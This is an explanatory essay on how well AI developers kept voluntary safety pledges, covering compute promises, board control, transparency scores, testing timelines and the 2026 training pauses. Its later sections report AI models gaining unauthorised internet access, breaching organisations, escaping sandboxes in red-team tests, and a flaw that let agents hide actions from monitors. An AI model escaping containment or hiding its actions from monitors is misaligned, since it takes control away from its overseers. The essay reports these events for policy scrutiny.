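Both limits are easy to check, but they are loose. Grok 4 was dishonest on 43% of that test's questions and would have passed. A model that answers just under 5% of restricted questions would also pass, but if each answer were independent, it would answer at least one in a set of twenty about 64% of the time. xAI says it plans to add more thresholds.

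Much of the rest of xAI's framework is optional. The company says it "may publish" its benchmark results and reviews of whether it follows the framework, and may withhold parts of them to protect public safety, national security or its intellectual property. It does let employees report violations anonymously and protects them from retaliation.

Despite the new framework, reviewers for the AI Safety Index moved xAI from fourth place to seventh in July 2026 and gave it a failing grade, along with Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index is a ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

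### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years, for research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company called this work superalignment and had set up a team for it, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. The evidence for the claims varies a lot in quality.

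| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 | OpenAI's own announcement |
| The team was sometimes "struggling for compute" | Leike's public posts after he resigned |
| The team never got close to 20% | Half a dozen unnamed sources |
| Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips | The same sources |
| Bob McGrew, a vice president, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped decide on them | The same sources; neither executive replied to Kahn |
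| The shortage got worse after the board briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023 | Five unnamed sources; another says it had existed from the start |

Leike is the best witness because he ran the team and spoke under his own name. But his complaint was about the last few months, and he wrote that his team struggled "sometimes". The posts Kahn quotes give no figure for the shortfall, so the claim that OpenAI didn't provide the amount it pledged depends on unnamed sources.

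The six sources' accounts still deserve a fair amount of weight. Six is a lot for a team of 25, even if some of them worked elsewhere in the company, and they had an obvious reason to stay anonymous. OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this clause, OpenAI had never enforced it and the company was fixing it.

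OODA Loop summarised an earlier press report in which a member of the team said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised computing power. This matches Kahn's account, but the same person may have spoken to both reporters, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, which is a bigger problem for the charge. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. In the roughly ten months the team existed, it should have received a little over 4% at 5% a year, or less than 2% under the last schedule. OpenAI could have given the team far less than 20% and still been on course to keep its promise by July 2027.

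The refused requests are therefore stronger evidence of an unmet pledge than the missing total. A company that plans to deliver most of the computing power later has less reason to turn down requests in the meantime and to disband the team that was supposed to use it. One source also said the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish an experiment in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

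The pledge was also becoming easier for OpenAI to keep as its computing power grew, because it covered a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023 and none of what it bought later. If OpenAI's computing power had later quadrupled, the pledge would have amounted to 5% of the new total.

OpenAI didn't reply to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike in a public post and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work to match the stakes. They emphasized rigorous testing of current models more than theories about how to make future ones safe.

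Later in 2024, OpenAI wrote in a letter that it was still keeping the commitment, and Altman said the same on social media. The company said the 20% was for safety work throughout OpenAI, not for one team, in which case disbanding the team didn't break the promise.

The July 2023 announcement makes it hard to accept OpenAI's reading that the pledge covered every kind of safety work. OpenAI introduced the new team and the computing power in the same sentence and said it was dedicating the 20% "to this effort". In a column published that month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira understood the computing power to be for the superalignment team. "This effort" could perhaps include people in other teams who worked on the same problem, but including every kind of safety work is a stretch. Even on OpenAI's reading, outsiders would need to know what the company counts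 as safety work and how much computing power that work uses to check whether it kept the pledge.

Competitive pressure is a more plausible explanation here than for the missing frameworks. A chip that runs safety experiments can't train the next model or serve customers at the same time, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Neglect is a poor explanation, because managers had to consider the requests to refuse them.

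Office politics could also explain why the team was refused computing power. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over it. He had voted to fire Altman, and he never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman was reinstated. That conflict may explain the shortage better than competition does if the shortage began only then, but it can't be the main cause if the one dissenting source is right that the team was short from the beginning.

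### Anthropic's trust and the board majority

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and their main power is to choose directors. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this power would grow as time passed and the company raised more money, and would cover a majority of the board within four years. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who advised Anthropic, likewise wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would gain the power to elect a majority "over time".

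The November 2024 date comes from TIME, which reported in May 2024 that the Trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors and that the number would rise to two in July and three in November. TIME relied on Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, and the company's incorporation documents.

According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis cross-posted from the blog AI Lab Watch, and its comments, the last step takes effect on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determines that Anthropic has raised $6 billion, whichever is earlier. A date in November 2024 implies that the board made this determination in about March 2024.

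The Trust filled its seats much more slowly.

| Date | Directors chosen by the Trust |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1 of 4 (Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent) |
| November 2024 | Still 1 of 4, with the right to choose three of five |
| Late May 2025 | 2 of 5 (Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins) |
| February 2026 | Probably 3 of 6 (Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, joins) |
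| Later in 2026 | 4 of 7 (Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joins) |

When Obsolete asked about the missing appointments on 22 May 2025, Anthropic didn't answer before publication. A week later, Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reported that the Trust had chosen Hastings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reported that Liddell was appointed in February 2026. Anthropic didn't announce that directors chosen by the Trust were a majority until Narasimhan joined. A majority requires four of the seven directors, so the Trust almost certainly chose Liddell too.

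The Trust thus got its majority at least fifteen months after it gained the right to one. The delay went against a reasonable expectation that Anthropic's general counsel had encouraged, but Anthropic met its own public limit of four years. A right to fill a seat from a certain day is not a promise to fill it on that day, so Obsolete went a little too far in writing that Anthropic "appears to have fallen short on a significant commitment".

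The delay went well beyond the few months it can easily take to find a good director, especially if candidates first have to sell shares in a competitor. The Trust itself was also short of people. Two of its five members left, in December 2023 and April 2024, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that Anthropic still listed only three at a later date. Competitive pressure explains little here, because a new director costs almost nothing and doesn't delay a model. Neglect or the shortage of trustees is a more likely cause.

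The vacancies mattered because the board approves changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to write the ASL-4 tests in advance, and in May it narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements. At both times, the Trust had chosen only one of the board's four directors.

They may also have left the Trust less secure. According to the AI Lab Watch analysis, amending the charter to change the Trust's powers requires the votes of certain stockholders and at least 75% of the board. On a board of four, the three directors the Trust had not chosen could meet the board threshold on their own. On a board of seven, six directors would have to agree, including at least three of the four chosen by the Trust. Nothing suggests that anyone tried to amend the charter this way, and AI Lab Watch wasn't sure how the rule fits with another passage that seems to protect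 the Trust.

It is hard to say whether an earlier majority would have voted differently. TIME concludes that the Trust's directors will face similar incentives to the rest of the board because they owe stockholders the same duties. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a director with few shares loses less from a delayed launch than a founder does. On the other hand, none of the four made a career in AI safety.

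The Trust also cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, a company spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*). It can only elect and remove its own directors, who could presumably dismiss the chief executive as a majority of the board.

Anthropic set out these powers again in 2026, when it filed to go public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes a special class of stock that lets the Trust fill most of the board's authorised seats. The seven co-founders get 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board now has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are Narasimhan and Liddell.

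## How well have companies kept their commitments overall?

Missed deadlines and rewritten clauses get more attention than reports published on time, which rarely make the news. Finding out how typical the failures are requires putting the same questions to many companies, as several groups have done. Their scores show how much companies do at a given moment, but only a survey repeated with the same questions can show whether they do less than before.

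### Scoring the White House commitments

The most direct check on a set of promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They scored all sixteen signatories: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the official text. For example, they scored the promise to protect model weights on secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights.

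A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase describes. The researchers searched model cards, policies, papers and blog posts up to 31 December 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, which isn't very high for yes-or-no questions, since two people guessing would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. The whole team settled the cases where the two scores differed.

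The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple last with 13.3%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and other ways to identify AI content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
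| Security of model weights | 23% |

The best result, for watermarking, is partly an artefact because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. Leaving out the four watermarking indicators lowers the overall average to about 47%.

The lowest score, for model weight security, is also uncertain. The paper's abstract gives it as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the detailed table. Under either figure, most companies had published nothing that earned a point.

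The reporting scores are the most relevant to the missing safety reports. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations.

Those five and Microsoft make up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Its six members scored highest. Each got at least 66.7%, and they averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Membership was the main way to earn a point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, but that was one point in 30, or 3.3 percentage points, so it explains little of the gap. A better explanation is that the commitments suited these companies. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the others hardly develop models and so have few weights to protect.

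### What a zero means

A zero in this study means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies could disclose more without harming themselves, since each security indicator had been met by at least one company.

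*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a later study, suggests how much difference disclosure can make. It found that eight of thirteen companies described how they prevent theft of their model weights, partly because the researchers had asked them to. The companies presumably had some of those measures in place before anyone asked.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. None of the 30 indicators covers when a company published its safety report, so OpenAI lost no points for publishing GPT-4o's late.

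The 53% average is therefore a rough measure of how much companies had shown by the end of 2024. It can't measure erosion, because Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, before most of the disputed changes.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is now in its fourth edition. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

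The column on safety frameworks uses indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings of companies' frameworks and last updated them in July 2026. SaferAI looks at how a company identifies and reduces risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for them, and who is responsible. SaferAI supplied evidence to the institute, but the institute's panel gave the grades.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
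|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

These grades are low, but most of the indicators measure good practice rather than whether companies kept their promises. A company can lose marks for not doing something it never agreed to do, such as endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The evidence does include one clear breach, since Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework sixteen months after the Paris deadline.

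Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower grade, one got a higher one and three stayed the same. The editions are fairly comparable, since 35 of the 37 indicators come from the previous edition and the panel gained only one new member, but some of the changes are tiny. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, yet the institute still gives it that grade in its own text.

xAI's decline is more substantial. A D requires at least 1.0, so it lost at least 0.35 points. Both new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, belong to the area called "current harms". To cause the whole drop, they would have had to lower xAI's score in that area by 2.1 points, roughly from a C to an F. xAI also didn't return the survey this time, so part of its decline may reflect missing information.

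The panel criticizes broken promises much more harshly in its comments than in its grades. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic kept its overall grade and has the best grade for its framework. A framework can lose its most important promise and still be more detailed than any other, so the grades are a poor measure of how much commitments have weakened. Axios concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode, and the index's main support for that conclusion is its findings about pause pledges.

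Over a longer period, the leaders' grades have risen. In the first edition, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reproduced in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The rise could reflect better practice, fuller answers to the survey or different questions.

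### Has transparency fallen?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index seems to provide the clearest evidence of decline. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to how people use their models. Two of the researchers also worked on the White House study.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
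| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who prepared the evidence | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |
| Questions | 100 | The same 100 | 100, of which 9 unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Stanford HAI announced the latest result, a 17-point drop, in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The drop is weak evidence of declining transparency because the questions, the companies and the way of collecting evidence all changed.

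The changes to the index's questions matter most. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition, said later editions would adjust the questions as the technology changed. For 2025, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions and altered 36, often making them stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for almost any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company could therefore lose many points even if it published the same information as before.

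The average also fell because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were scored for the first time. Midjourney and xAI got only 14 points each. Without the four new companies, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. The comparison is still imperfect, because five companies from the 2024 edition are missing from the 2025 edition.

All fourteen companies scored in 2024 prepared their own reports, and many used them to publish information for the first time. That probably explains much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. In 2025, Anthropic and Mistral no longer took part, so the researchers had to look for the evidence themselves. A company's cooperation clearly affects its score. After the researchers sent companies their initial scores in 2025, the companies' corrections and new disclosures raised the average by almost ten points.

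Wan and colleagues list six declines among the companies that returned. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Adding new companies can't explain these declines, but the stricter questions might. The questions are less likely to explain all of Meta's loss, because Amazon and Google faced the same questions, also prepared their own reports, and lost far less.

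Two other findings don't depend on the scores. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not those of its 2025 model. Companies have also become less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted (74%) prepared a report, compared with 7 of 23 (30%) in 2025. The two lists of companies differ, but the newcomers alone are very unlikely to explain such a large fall.

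Companies have therefore probably become less open, though by much less than 17 points. No company's White House or Seoul summit commitments included disclosing its energy use or training data sources, so the decline doesn't show that companies broke more safety promises.

One question does come close to the reporting pledge. To score on it, a company must have tested its model's risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model. Only four of the thirteen did so: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Twelve published tests of their models' capabilities. Amazon, Google and Meta received credit for safety evaluations in the White House study but did not meet this stricter standard. Wan and colleagues scored only one flagship model per company, which for OpenAI was o3, so the missing report on GPT-4.1 didn't count against it.

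### What the scores can say about causes

These scores can't show why a company became less open or weakened a promise. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies treat their computing resources as a competitive advantage. But IBM got every available point for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral got none. The market doesn't force companies to be that secretive, so much of the difference must come from their own choices.

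The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses and aren't competing to build the most capable model. Their openness is consistent with competitive pressure making the leading developers secretive, but also with business customers asking for more documentation than consumers do.

The last two editions of the transparency index are also nineteen months apart, so even if their questions had been identical, competitive pressure or a changed political climate could have explained a fall in scores equally well.

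## Did competition cause the changes?

Documents and scores can show that a company loosened a rule near a launch, but they rarely show what worried the people who loosened it. Some insiders have since talked to reporters. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also had to decide whether to stop training while their rivals continued, which further tests how much competition governs them.

### From months of testing to days

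On 10 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was allowing only days to check a new model for dangers, when it had once allowed months. The newspaper's eight sources were all OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts six months of tests for GPT-4 with days for o3, which OpenAI released the following week.

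One tester called the change "reckless" and said this was the time to be "more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, replied that the company had a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

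His reply fits the framework that OpenAI published five days later, which relies heavily on automated tests. If software can do in hours what took experts weeks, testing can be shorter without being less thorough. But the people doing the testing told the Financial Times that it had become less thorough and that they lacked resources.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the cut in testing time. Between early February and mid-April 2025, OpenAI released deep research, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It could hardly have spent six months testing each one, and it could reuse much of its earlier work. Comparing o3 with o1, the previous flagship, is fairer because o1 was only about four months older. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR, speaking under its own name, said it had "relatively little time"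 with o3 and ran shorter tests than it had on o1. OpenAI rejected the claim that it had compromised on safety.

The sources gave more than one motive. According to The Decoder, some said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. But a tester quoted by Windows Central blamed demand, saying that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less and now wanted to release models faster because more people wanted them. Demand would also hurry a company with no competitors, though not as much, because its customers couldn't go elsewhere.

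Shorter testing didn't in itself break a promise, because neither the public pledges nor OpenAI's framework set a minimum time. JikGuard mentions a more serious concern, that testers had worked on less advanced versions of the models. Even a long test of a less advanced version can miss dangers in the finished product.

This is still the best evidence from 2025 that competition affected safety work. Several people close to the testing named rivals as the reason, and METR confirmed that it had less time for testing. The evidence is weakest on motive, because employees below senior leadership often have to guess why their company made a decision.

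### Accusations, admissions and dates

Outside critics were more certain. After OpenAI published its competitor clause, the AI researcher Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that "what really governs their decisions is competitive pressure". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Neither claimed to know how OpenAI had reached its decision, and both had criticised the industry for years, so their comments add little evidence beyond the text of the clause.

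Former employees have seen more, but they mostly describe a general rush. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) mentions a former OpenAI researcher who had warned of an arms race. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a rush towards self-improving AI. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power is unusual because it concerned one specific promise.

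Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make the risks of AI more acute. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called that race "very real". He argued that Anthropic counteracts it by setting an example, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do so. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

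Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but said that it doesn't always. He also pointed out that a company that races to lead by example encourages others to race. In an earlier interview, Amodei described a different pressure, saying that trillions of dollars of capital were lined up against him if he proposed even slight restraint. Investors may want speed because they fear a rival, or just because they want their money back sooner.

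None of these statements ties a particular change in 2024 or 2025 to a particular rival's launch. Timing alone is weak evidence of a link because rivals release models so often. For example, OpenAI published its rewritten framework three weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and announced that it had taken first place in a public ranking. But if OpenAI had four serious rivals, each releasing three major models a year at random times, any date it picked would have about a 51% chance of falling within three weeks after a rival's launch.

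### What changed in Washington and Paris

The political explanation starts with the end of the Biden administration, which had collected the White House commitments. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

The Paris summit followed three weeks later. France called it the AI Action Summit, although Britain had called the first of these meetings the AI Safety Summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI, not its safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement, and within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

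OpenAI and other companies had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, but those agreements fell away under Trump, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The institute survived under a new name, so some of the cooperation may have too. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also blamed politics, describing a laissez-faire climate that had limited what earlier safety policy could achieve.

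If companies made their promises partly to please the Biden administration, its departure would explain why so many of the episodes fall between February and July 2025. This explanation also fits OpenAI's removal of persuasion, because any rule about political manipulation had become contentious in Washington.

Goldman and Kahn report that a draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act similarly made tests for disinformation risks voluntary, and that some members of the European Parliament objected. The drafters had no competing product to launch, which suggests that someone could downgrade this risk without competitive pressure. But AI companies had a say in the drafting, so the two decisions weren't fully independent.

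The dates are also the best argument against politics as a general cause. Anthropic extended its testing interval, dropped its fixed safety margin and broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, before the presidential election. OpenAI published GPT-4o's safety report about twelve weeks late in summer 2024, after the team that was supposed to get a fifth of its computing power had broken up. But nine of the original Seoul signatories had finished frameworks at about the time of the Paris summit, when governments were losing interest in safety.

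### Unreliable tests and no penalties

METR noted that the frameworks might change as developers understood the risks better and improved their tests. On this account, companies had to rewrite their rules because they had written precise ones for things they couldn't measure precisely.

Unreliable tests are a good reason to change a rule, but they don't determine whether the new rule should be looser. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can add a wider safety margin or drop the rule that depends on the test. Anthropic has done both. It activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out the danger, and less than a year later it gave ambiguous evidence as one reason for abandoning its unilateral promise to pause. Competitive pressure may have influenced which option it chose.

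The lack of a penalty is a better explanation than immature science for broken promises that didn't depend on the science. OpenAI knew how to publish a report on GPT-4o, and Mistral could have written a framework. A company can also break a promise without anyone deciding to when responsibilities are unclear. A former OpenAI employee told a journalist in April 2025 that safety procedures were so siloed that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had done it, or who was responsible.

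Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology drew a similar lesson from the missing safety reports, telling Goldman and Kahn that "voluntary commitments only go so far". She also worried that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their models approached it. If nobody can punish a company for doing this, it can be tempted to do so even without competitors.

### Google DeepMind adds what OpenAI removed

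Google DeepMind's framework doesn't fit the pattern of a simple race, in which one company's cut gives the others a reason to cut too. The company published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) summarises it as covering both misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers didn't intend. OpenAI's framework at that time had one sentence on misaligned models.

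On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3 of its framework, which provided the clearer contrast by adding a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the new version also covers models that might try to stop people from switching them off or modifying them.

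Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites both Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's, so Google knew what its competitors had done. It could easily have justified leaving manipulation out, and the federal government wasn't asking for it either. Two months earlier, in its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risks.

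A company has to do little about a new threshold until a model gets near it, though, so Google DeepMind could gain a reputation for thoroughness with almost no effort. In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still called this threshold "exploratory". By then it had at least done some research on manipulation, in a study that randomly assigned people to an AI explicitly steered towards manipulating them, an AI without that steering, or a comparison group with no AI. It measured how often the AI tried to manipulate people and how well this worked.

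This weakens the argument that persuasion was too hard to measure. OpenAI may have been right that no good test existed in April 2025, but Google DeepMind responded to the same difficulty by adding a provisional threshold and working on a test. The threshold was still in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it published on 17 April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, this was the only version the company released without an announcement.

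Google tightened its written safety rules in 2025, but it isn't a simple counterexample to competitive pressure. Between those two revisions, it rushed Gemini 2.5 Pro out to hundreds of millions of people without a safety report. If competition affected Google's safety work that year, it did so at the launch, when a three-week delay would have put the company at a disadvantage.

### OpenAI rates ChatGPT agent as High

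OpenAI made a choice that is harder to dismiss as requiring little sacrifice. On 17 July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so for any model. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying the rating as a precaution.

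A High rating requires extra monitoring, which costs money, and stricter refusals, which annoy scientists with legitimate questions. The evidence was uncertain enough that OpenAI could have defended a lower rating, and few outsiders could have proved it wrong. OpenAI still chose the High rating, which a company that always resolved doubt in favour of speed would not have done.

But Anthropic had activated ASL-3 two months earlier on similar grounds. OpenAI could match that precaution without falling behind Anthropic, and a lower rating might have made it look careless by comparison. This is the upward pressure that Amodei describes, in which competition can also strengthen safeguards. The launch still went ahead, so the rating shows that OpenAI would pay for protections under competition, but not that it would delay a launch.

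### The pauses of 2026

A year later, OpenAI did accept a delay when it halted some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It said its standards had to stay ahead of the risks of developing and testing models internally, and that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

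On 20 September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and said the agents hadn't found an easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors.

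A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

OpenAI wrote in a 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*, that it had made the September pause "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing what standards its rivals were following. In the earlier hypothetical payoff table, a company in that position always does better by not pausing.

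The table leaves out the harm a company's model can do to the company itself. Another escape could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and investigations, so OpenAI would have had a selfish reason to stop even without rivals. Pauses after an incident therefore show that companies sometimes stop despite competition, but they are weaker evidence of what a company will do when the danger falls mainly on other people.

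Anthropic's decision in November is a better test because no incident prompted it. The company delayed its next model's pre-training from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models' capabilities. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay.

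Anthropic's policy didn't require any of this unless the company had clear evidence of a lasting lead. But Anthropic was ahead, or close to it, and a leader can withstand a delay more easily than a company that is catching up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made this point about Amodei's first essay, noting that the company asking for a slowdown was in the lead and preparing to sell shares. He agreed that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and concluded that the industry shouldn't regulate itself.

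The financial cost is also unclear. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges had unsettled some of the companies' customers. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, according to UA.News. UA.News also quotes the journalist Reed Albergotti, who argues that slowing down suits the companies because each new model costs so much more than the last. The share price is weak evidence for his argument, since a broker issued a favourable first rating of the shares on the same day.

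### Asking to be slowed down

The companies also asked for help while they paused. That summer, employees of leading developers had signed an open letter calling for preparations to slow the frontier if necessary. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says the letter drew more attention after the Hugging Face attack. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's appeal for help. Sam Altman told his staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

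Part of the difficulty is legal, because the authorities may treat competitors who agree to hold back a product as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. By November he was proposing legislation, because he thought only a law could ensure that most companies complied. Altman and Greg Brockman asked for shared safety standards on the same day.

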